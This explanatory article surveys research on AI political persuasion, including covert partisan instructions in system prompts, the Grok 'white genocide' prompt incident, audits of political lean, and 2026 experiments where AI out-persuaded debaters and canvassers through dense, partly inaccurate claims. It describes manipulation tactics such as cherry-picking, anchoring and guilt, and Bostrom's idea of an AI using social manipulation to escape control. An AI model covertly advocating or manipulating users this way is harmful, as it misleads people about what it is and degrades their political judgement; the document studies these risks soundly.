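# How a highly capable AI could argue a partisan position, and why users could find it hard to counter

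## What it means for an AI to argue a partisan position

A partisan advocate is an AI system that argues for one political side or position, whether or not it discloses this. Such systems could already reach many people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, with politics among the subjects, and cites reports that campaigns now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

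Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise the minimum wage. The chatbot says it should, because a rise gives more money to workers who spend most of what they earn. When the user asks whether employers would cut jobs, the chatbot cites studies that found little or no loss of employment after past rises. When the user mentions an uncle who runs a café on thin margins, the chatbot replies that higher pay can reduce the cost of replacing staff who quit. After ten minutes, the user has read perhaps thirty claims, all of which may be true. But some economists have found that minimum wage rises do reduce employment, and the chatbot has not mentioned their work. Under a different instruction, the same model could have spent the ten minutes arguing against the rise, citing shorter hours, automation and the café's closure.

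### A lean, open advocacy and covert advocacy

A reader cannot tell from the transcript alone why the chatbot argued as it did. The model may have a political lean, meaning that its answers tend to favour one side across many questions and many users. A lean can arise without anyone intending it. It often shows only in small choices, such as which consideration comes first or which objection gets a full sentence, and a model with a lean will usually still set out the other side when a user asks.

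Open advocacy is different because the user knows the AI is arguing for one side and can give its claims less weight. For example, a campaign may run a chatbot under its own name, or the user may have asked for the best possible case for a rise.

In covert advocacy, someone has instructed the model to argue one side and the user does not know. The instruction is usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or operator gives a model and that users normally do not see. To the user, the chatbot looks like an ordinary assistant answering an ordinary question.

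All of these could produce the same replies about the minimum wage, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Establishing a lean requires asking the model many questions, including mirror-image ones, and looking for a pattern. Covert advocacy can be uncovered by obtaining the model's instructions or training data. "Partisan advocate" covers both the open and the covert kind, and a model with a lean becomes one when its replies start to make a case. The line between a lean and advocacy is not sharp, but it matters for reading the research. In nearly all the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the model which side to argue, so the results describe deliberate advocacy and apply to a mere lean only with caution.

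### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Both definitions draw on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind.

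That account separates persuasion from two other kinds of influence: coercion, which relies on threats or other incentives nobody could refuse, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. The target of persuasion can, at least in theory, resist it. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Some philosophers use the word only for the rational form, and Simon (2026) does much the same in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, where he contrasts persuasion, which offers reasons a person can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives. The broader usage fits the experiments better because they measure how far opinions moved, and an invented statistic can move an opinion as surely as a sound one.

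For AI systems, El-Sayed and colleagues base the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation on the output. A rationally persuasive output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is likely to have such an effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. This makes them easier to apply to language models than the many older accounts of manipulation that require intent, because it is far from clear what would count as intent in one.

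Manipulation doesn't have to involve a lie. El-Sayed and colleagues borrow a distinction from bioethics between influence that bypasses reason, which works outside a person's awareness, and influence that counters reason, which stirs up an emotion the person notices but acts on against their better judgement. In the minimum wage conversation, an advocate might bypass the user's reason by opening with a very high figure for the proposed wage so that the real proposal seems modest. It might instead counter the user's reason by making them feel guilty about the last underpaid waiter who served them. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. One widely used definition requires this, but critics offer counterexamples, and the guilt trip seems to be one, since its target can usually see what is happening.

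A partisan advocate can work in either way, because the side it argues for doesn't determine the means it uses. An advocate for or against the rise could give the user good evidence and explain its limits fairly. An advocate against it could instead make up a wave of café closures. In practice the two forms mix. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body, and they concede that the theoretical distinction is hard to maintain.

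Two of their cases fall close to that line and bear directly on politics. The first is cherry-picking, the omission or selective sharing of relevant information, which they list among the ways of altering the environment in which a person chooses. The minimum wage advocate did this throughout. It gave relevant facts, as rational persuasion should, but its selection steered the user away from facts that might have mattered more. The second is rational argument in technical terms that the audience cannot follow. They write in a table note that such argument does not count as rational persuasion at all and veers towards manipulation in disguise. By that standard, a sound argument can be manipulative for a reader who cannot follow it.

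A chatbot that passes for a neutral assistant while following an instruction to argue one side misleads users about what it is, even when its claims are true and its arguments clear. Users then trust its selection of facts more than they would trust a campaigner's.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. Its procedure is a good example of how research on AI persuasion works.

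1. Each participant receives a political issue at random, rates their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and writes a short explanation of their view.
2. Chance decides whether the participant goes on to a conversation with an AI advocate or joins a control group that has no persuasive conversation.
3. The advocate argues for a stance that the researchers fixed in advance. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.
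4. Everyone answers the same opinion questions again.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between the group that talked to the advocate and the control group.

In an invented example, two large groups both begin with average support of 40 for a minimum wage rise. After talking to an advocate for the rise, the first group averages 52. The control group, which did not talk to the advocate, averages 41. The advocate's effect is 52 − 41 = 11 points. The first group rose by 12, but the control group rose by a point without the advocate's help, perhaps because answering a question twice makes some people reconsider. Random assignment lets researchers treat 41 as the average the first group would have reached without the conversation. If people had chosen whether to chat, those who did might have been more curious or less settled in their views from the start, and the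 comparison would mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the conversation.

Two groups formed by chance rarely have exactly the same starting point. Suppose the first group had begun at 41 and the control group at 40, and that each extra point of initial support is associated with an extra 0.8 points of final support. Then 0.8 points of the 11-point gap reflect the head start, and the estimate drops to 10.2. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for initial opinion this way by default, which also makes the estimates more precise.

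An effect of 11 points is an average, so it does not mean that 11% of people changed sides. Everybody could have moved by 11 points, or one person in five could have moved by 55 while the rest stayed put. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

An effect measured in points on a 0 to 100 scale can't be compared directly with one measured on a scale from 1 to 7, so researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread. If the standard deviation of support for the minimum wage rise is 25 points, an 11-point effect is 11 ÷ 25 = 0.44 standard deviations. A shift of 0.7 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.6 is also about 0.44. Where opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of this size moves someone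 from the middle of the original distribution to a point above about two-thirds of it. However, the result depends on how much people already agree. If nearly everyone holds a similar view, the standard deviation might be only 10 points, and the same 11-point effect would look enormous at 1.1 standard deviations. Researchers still need a common unit to pool results from different studies. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an analysis that combined seven studies published between 2023 and 2025.

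Several things can distort the results of such an experiment. A pleasant chat might make people more agreeable whatever its subject, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had their 2026 control group talk to ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. People whom the advocate irritates might quit before the final questions, which would make the remaining participants look more persuaded than the full group was. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment. The main results held when the researchers reran the analysis assuming that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

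Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and answer accordingly, which is harder to rule out. Follow-up surveys offer a partial check, because politeness towards a researcher should not last for months. In the 2025 work, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. When the 2026 team surveyed its participants again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, small but still distinguishable from zero. Those remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness. The follow-up can't show how much of the 11-point drop was politeness wearing off, since people forget real arguments as well.

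### From "social manipulation" to "superhuman persuasion"

Concern about persuasive machines predates chatbots that could argue well. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which an AI would use to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wanted. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the others as intelligence amplification, strategising, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counted as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. Bostrom's category of social manipulation covered both honest and dishonest means, while a later paraphrase in *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) lists manipulation and rhetorical persuasion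 separately.

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted on social media that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this could have very strange results. *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (Lee, 2023) reported the remark as a warning. Altman did not say what "superhuman" meant. A natural reading is ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders, which is far less than Bostrom required.

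This change of order makes the problem more ordinary and more immediate. Bostrom's manipulator was a superintelligence with its own plan, but a system that is exceptional only at persuasion could work for a party, a lobby or a government without having a plan. There are also commercial reasons to expect such a system early. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a natural, profitable and easy-to-train use of AI models. The opinion scale in the experiments above shows why training might be easy, since it gives developers a score to optimize. Power could also become concentrated in the companies that build the models. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the best system, its supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions the system will argue for.

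In experiments, AI systems changed people's opinions more in text conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Whether this amounts to superhuman persuasion outside a paid study is still disputed, and Tadepalli thinks it does not.

By October 2025, Altman's concern had shifted from deliberate persuasion to influence that no one intends. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described to the economist Tyler Cowen a world in which everyone talks to one model that keeps learning from them, and "it just subtly convinces you of something." He found this scarier than either a malicious user or an AI that seizes power on purpose. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

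## How a model comes to favour one side

Altman later worried that a model might sway people without anyone telling it to. The easiest cases to follow are those in which someone gave the model that instruction.

### An instruction in the system prompt

The company that runs a chatbot writes its system prompt, and so does any business that builds a product on someone else's model. Adding one sentence to the prompt can make the chatbot favour one side within minutes, without retraining. Users see only the replies, though they may still notice if the instruction is clumsy. The best-known example involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X.

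On 13 May 2025, Musk shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated murdered farmers of any race, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. At about 3:15 the next morning, Pacific time, someone changed Grok's prompt. For hours afterwards, the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted, whatever people asked. A baseball podcast got this response when it asked for a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a dog show photo with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers, Newsday (2025)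 reported. When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, according to SpaceDaily.

Late on 15 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not say who had made the change or how anyone could have done so unnoticed. Gizmodo suspected Musk but conceded it had no proof. In February, xAI had already blamed an employee for an instruction that made Grok censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

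Golbeck inferred from the near-identical replies that someone had "hard-coded" the answer and mistakenly made it appear far too often. If Grok had made the same points only to people who asked about South Africa, far fewer users would have suspected anything.

Later changes were less conspicuous. In July 2025, Grok received a new instruction to assume that some media information is biased, and Fortune (2025) reported that users saw its answers move to the right. In another case, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk said he would fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

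New York Times reporters measured the drift by running Grok with xAI's old system prompts and asking it 41 political questions, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. The prompt let xAI move Grok quickly but not precisely, since about a third of the answers had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025).

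Where a company keeps its prompt secret, an outsider can still watch for changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose:

1. An auditor puts the same open-ended political questions to a chatbot many times, and does so again at a later date.
2. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages each batch, and measures how similar the two averages are.
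3. The software then shuffles replies between the batches over and over. If chance alone rarely makes the batches look as different as they really were, something has changed.

One test for partisan instructions compares a chatbot with its own past. When prompts told a model to believe a conspiracy theory but never to mention it, the test was correct in 98% to 100% of comparisons, even though the questions were about politics in general. It was also correct in all 50 comparisons in a trial built on Grok 4's real prompt. However, because it relies on a chatbot's past, it would miss one that had a partisan instruction from the day it launched.

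### Post-training and training data

A prompt works on top of habits the model already has, many of which come from post-training. Timoneda (2026) describes the usual sequence in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Developers train the model on questions paired with good answers. The model then writes several answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and human annotators rank these from best to worst. A reward model learns to score answers as the annotators would, and the developers adjust the main model until its answers score well. Political questions go through the same process, so somebody has to decide whether a good answer about abortion takes a position, whose views it includes, and how it treats a user who disagrees. If the annotators or their rulebook favour one side, the model can learn to favour it too, even on questions that no annotator saw.

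The developer controls all of this, except that anyone can retrain an open-weight model (one released for download). Users see none of it, but researchers can compare a model before and after post-training if the developer releases both versions. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) did this with seven small models from American, French and Chinese companies. They wrote 79 scenarios in which two countries clashed, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They then swapped the countries' roles, so that a model that merely blamed the aggressor would show no preference for either country.

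Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from where their maker is based. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, though only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. This evidence is only suggestive. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of each shift makes chance a less likely explanation. The result also doesn't show that any government ordered the shift. Chinese rules do require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", as Timoneda notes, but the shift might also come from annotators who share the views common around them.

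In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) trace political leans further back, to the text on which a model first trains. They sampled the training data of three open models. Most documents had no political slant, but each dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. On eight policy issues, including welfare and migration, the documents' stances correlated strongly with the models' (0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Most of the models already had these stances before any post-training.

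A model can develop this kind of lean without anyone intending it. Developers choose which text to collect and filter, but the political stances in the pretraining datasets were so similar that switching between them might change little. That similarity also weakens the evidence that the data causes the lean, because without a right-leaning dataset, there was no way to see whether a model trained on one would lean right.

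Bladon and Bent blame post-training and Ceron and colleagues blame the data, but the first study asked about conflicts between countries and the second about domestic policy. Bladon and Bent also concede that models might have preferences before post-training that the study's multiple-choice questions don't reveal. Earlier results in *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) are consistent with both causes contributing. In a simulated US election, Llama-3-70B chose Joe Biden over Trump 85 times in 100 before post-training and every time after it. Mixtral's count for Biden rose from 47 to 100.

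Counting documents works only when a developer publishes its training data. Otherwise auditors have to question the model, and a single average score can mislead them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out.

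### What a leaning model does to people who talk to it

Potter and colleagues also tested whether such a lean affects voters. They recruited 935 registered US voters while Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. Of these, 695 had five exchanges about Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but the replies from all three were more favourable to Biden, even when the voter supported Trump.

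Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after. Compared with the control group, talking to a model raised Biden's share by between 1.5 and 2.3 points. The paper's headline figure is that Biden's lead among those who talked to a model grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This larger figure counts each person as one vote for whichever candidate they lean towards, so an undecided participant who moved from 50 to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. About 24% of the undecided moved towards Biden, while his supporters, who already gave him 93 points on average, did not change. Some Trump supporters found the chatbot biased and hardened their views.

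These are models from 2024, and Potter and colleagues could not say whether the models' lean or something else about the conversation caused the shift. Fisher, Feng and colleagues addressed this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) by assigning the model's side at random. Their 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to GPT-3.5 without knowing that a hidden instruction might have made it liberal or conservative.

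In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise the split after discussing it with the chatbot. Democrats who used the conservative version of the chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. The two versions used much the same persuasive techniques but stressed different things, such as security or fairness. Only 54% of those who used a partisan version recognised that it was biased. The researchers found no sign that recognising the bias reduced its influence on them, though the sample was too small to be sure.

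In the other task, participants gave opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The conservative chatbot lowered support for liberal causes among both Democrats and Republicans. The liberal chatbot had no more effect on support for those causes than the supposedly neutral control, because the control had also moved both groups to the left, though Fisher and colleagues had not asked it to.

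Aldahoul and Ibrahim found that voters who discussed a policy issue with a model shifted towards its measured position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Researchers arranged all of these conversations, which matters a good deal for how far the result applies to everyday use.

### Deciding what the model will argue

An owner can also favour a side by deciding what the model will refuse to say. When Potter and colleagues asked 18 models about the drawbacks of each candidate's policies, the models refused 36% of the time for Biden and 17% for Trump. The companies may not have planned this, but a voter who wanted the case against both men would have got the case against Trump more reliably.

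Timoneda looked for such patterns in six current assistants. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which the users differed only in the political views they revealed before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused to take a position in only 7% of its answers, and its position varied with the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), it averaged 8.4 with strong liberals and 4.8 with strong conservatives. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 usually refused, but when it took a position, it was firmly anti-abortion with conservatives and mildly so with liberals. The figures for Claude and Grok are based on relatively few answers.

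The six systems held back on abortion even though they could take sides, since all of them went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza. Some of that restraint comes from rules that developers write and some from training, and Timoneda concludes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. Users know even less, because someone who gets a refusal cannot know that a person with other views got an answer. Finding the difference takes an audit like Timoneda's, which has to be repeated because models change. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, the chatbot stopped accommodating liberals on abortion but went on accommodating conservatives, while its average position stayed flat.

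### Why power may flow to suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. Even if everyone had equal access, the company supplying the AI would keep its influence.

Suppose two campaigns use one model to argue for and against a minimum wage rise, and every voter talks to both advocates. Post-training has left the model slightly better at arguing for the rise, so it moves people 10 points towards it and only 7 points away. If the effects simply add up, voters end up 3 points more favourable, and neither campaign can see why from its own transcripts. The supplier could gain a larger advantage by refusing to serve one side, but the rejected campaign would notice. A milder imbalance is plausible even if nobody plans it. Potter and colleagues cite research in which models told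 to argue against their usual left-leaning view in a debate kept drifting back to it.

The supplier can also change a model's political slant overnight. Timoneda describes control over a model's behaviour as control over a form of political speech that can change without notice and that nobody outside the company checks for political content. During the Grok episode, the investor Paul Graham worried about owners editorialising widely used AIs on the fly.

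Several things limit this power. Campaigns could switch to a rival supplier, or retrain an open-weight model to argue whatever they like. Musk's difficulties with Grok also suggest that control is less exact than the argument assumes. *Grokipedia*, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is another example. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates from each sentence whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. The software rated nine in ten Republican biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's versions, compared with about half of the Democratic ones. But the most liberal politicians' biographies were further left than Wikipedia's, so the two ends of the spectrum were further apart overall. The software cannot fully distinguish endorsing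 a politician's views from describing them.

If Musk were using the encyclopedia to help his candidates, Republicans in races where his political action committee spent heavily should have received more favourable treatment than other Republicans. Koch and Posztos found no such difference, but with only 27 of these politicians, they could rule out only a fairly large one.

Steering ordinary users may also achieve little. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found only a very small shift. A supplier's choices would probably matter more where campaigns already use its model to persuade people, because those conversations are about politics from the start.

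## AI against expert human persuaders

What a campaign gains by giving its conversations to an AI depends on how well people would have handled them. In mid-2025, research suggested that AI was about as persuasive as a person. A year later, AI had beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations.

### Rough parity in 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. The search, which ended in May 2025, found 112 papers. Seven met the researchers' conditions, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. The researchers measured the gap between AI and humans in standard deviations, corrected for small samples (Hedges' g), with positive values meaning that AI was more persuasive. The average was 0.02, and the data were compatible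 with a true average from about −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that range runs from about one point in favour of humans to about two points in favour of AI.

The individual results varied widely, and about three-quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the model, the format and the topic together, AI did about half a standard deviation better against humans in live conversation than in single messages. But they were estimating six quantities from 12 comparisons, the same analysis ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, and they warn that the analysis may fit noise.

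*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the seven experiments, which did find a clear AI lead. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions while a chat partner pushed them towards the right answer on some and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers and human persuaders earned money for success. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%). However, Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on, while the humans' did not. The human persuaders were also ordinary online recruits with no particular skill in persuasion.

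Comparisons with professional campaign material were less favourable to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a test in which GPT-4's political messages did about as well as those of professional consultants. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,267 people for an experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisement. It might still have been cheaper. Simon reports the group's estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people.

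Chen (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that by March 2026 newer models had overtaken standard campaign advertisements in persuasiveness, though some models did better than others.

### The 2026 contest

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in live conversation, which is a harder test than comparing it with an advertisement that cannot answer questions. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and 295 human persuaders tried to influence 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported the work. The researchers published their plans for each experiment before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

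Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policies. Participants rated a proposal such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide or admitting more immigrants. Each proposal included a drawback, such as "even if it puts a strain on public services" for immigration. Software then paired each participant with an AI advocate, a human persuader who was then online, or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human. They could leave after two turns, but the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

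The AI persuaders were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o) and two versions of Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6). In the policy conversations, each was prompted to supply a lot of information, the strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues found most effective in 2025. The two versions of Claude were the strongest, according to the newsletter *Import AI 462* by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

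Four groups of people argued against the AI's record:

- **Random laypeople** came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than they did.
- **Tournament winners** were laypeople who had come through a four-round online persuasion contest. The contest gave them practice, though it told them only whether they had advanced. AI led them by 5.6 points.
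- **Elite debaters** had competed at world championships. Before the experiment, each held about five practice conversations with real participants, which took around an hour and a half. AI led them by 4.6 points.
- **Professional canvassers** were 19 people from a British fundraising firm who had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance. AI led them by 5.9 points.

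The experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and the most persuasive could win bonuses of £1,000.

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group, while AI moved them by 12.8 points, a lead of 5.9 points and nearly twice the effect. The debaters were more persuasive than random laypeople by about 3.6 points, which is less than AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters.

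An average can hide an exceptional individual, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each persuader. Only three of the 318 estimates were clearly above the AI's, while about 16 would have been by luck if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. The researchers estimated that a new recruit from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. That figure assumes that ability within each group follows a bell curve, and it is weaker evidence about rare political talents unlike the people tested.

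The AI's lead held on all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. It was larger among people who initially opposed the proposal. The lead was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. Part of this difference could be a ceiling effect, since a person who already rates a policy at 85 can move up only 15 points. The lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

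Uneven dropout does not explain the result either. About 4% to 5% of participants in the policy experiments left before giving a final opinion, and in two of the experiments, people talking to humans were more likely to leave. The AI was still more persuasive in a pessimistic calculation that allowed for this imbalance.

Both the models and the test conditions changed between the parity found in 2025 and the clear lead found in 2026, so the difference doesn't measure how fast the models improved. Most of the models in the 2026 results were newer than those in the meta-analysis, but they also held live conversations, whereas many earlier systems had written a single message, and they followed a prompt that researchers had already tested for persuasiveness. The two sets of results don't show how much each change contributed.

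### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the first experiment, the debaters had received no feedback on how persuasive they were. Champion debaters learn to win over judges, which may not prepare them well to change the mind of a stranger at home. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore brought 43 debaters back and gave them a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and look through their old conversations, each marked with how much the listener's opinion had changed. At any point in a conversation, they could also see what the AI would have written in their place.

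After all this, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters comes from a separate experiment, so the half-point difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of coaching.

The researchers suspected that the AI's advantage lay in throughput, the amount of text an advocate can produce in a given time, so they also tried limiting it. Based on the debaters' earlier conversations, they aimed for AI messages averaging 51 words, with a delay of about 92 seconds before each.

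The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 61 over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6, or about 44 words. If it averages that for the remaining conversations, its overall average will be 51. The method matched only the average length, so an individual reply could still be much longer or shorter than a human one.

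With these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters, the strongest human group in the study, fell to 0.0. A campaign would have no reason to impose such limits on its own system, so a human opponent would face the faster version.

### How much claim density explains

Why would a slower AI persuade less? Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims, and the restricted AI about 12. (Both figures describe AI, and neither is the number of claims a debater made.)

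The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups, which fits this explanation. The relationship was logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims added about the same amount of persuasive effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is roughly 1.6 doublings. If the number of claims accounted for the whole loss of about 4.1 points, each doubling added around 2.5 points.

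Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, its ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points. Its ratings for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only six or seven. Listeners rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human, but this did not make up for the smaller amount of information it gave them.

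The researchers then compared human and AI conversations while adjusting for the number of claims. The gap between humans and AI shrank to 0.9 points excluding the restricted AI, and was an estimated 1.4 points in the humans' favour including it. Neither difference could be reliably distinguished from zero.

These results don't settle whether the claims themselves change people's minds. The speed limit shortened messages, which meant fewer claims but also less room to explain a reason or answer an objection, and a listener who waits a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest. The figure of 89% comes from comparing the averages of a small number of groups, where a close fit is easier to get than among thousands of individuals. The adjusted comparison is also imprecise. Its margin of error allows for an AI advantage of up to three points unrelated to the number of claims, more than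 half of the AI's lead over the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to evaluate claims and think of counterarguments. If so, making 37 claims would be persuasive in large part because it is hard to examine them all. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that randomly varied the number of claims while keeping message length and pace the same.

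### False claims worked about as well as true ones

If the amount of information persuades people, its accuracy matters. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from every persuader's messages and check each one against the web. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Listeners barely distinguished accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the accuracy of the claims and how listeners judged them was 0.05, where 0 would mean no relation. People who heard more inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as people who heard more accurate ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims also had about the same association with changes of opinion. The software will have made mistakes, and random mistakes push a correlation towards zero, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.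 It would still have to be much higher for listeners' reactions to serve as a check on false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy the systems. They add that an accurate AI advocate that supplies a lot of information could leave people better informed, and that cheap advocacy could help small charities, grassroots activists and people without a lawyer compete with richer opponents. They argue that because much human political advocacy is already selective or misleading, the overall effect depends on whether AI is more or less truthful than the persuasion it replaces.

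### Donations from a £1 bonus
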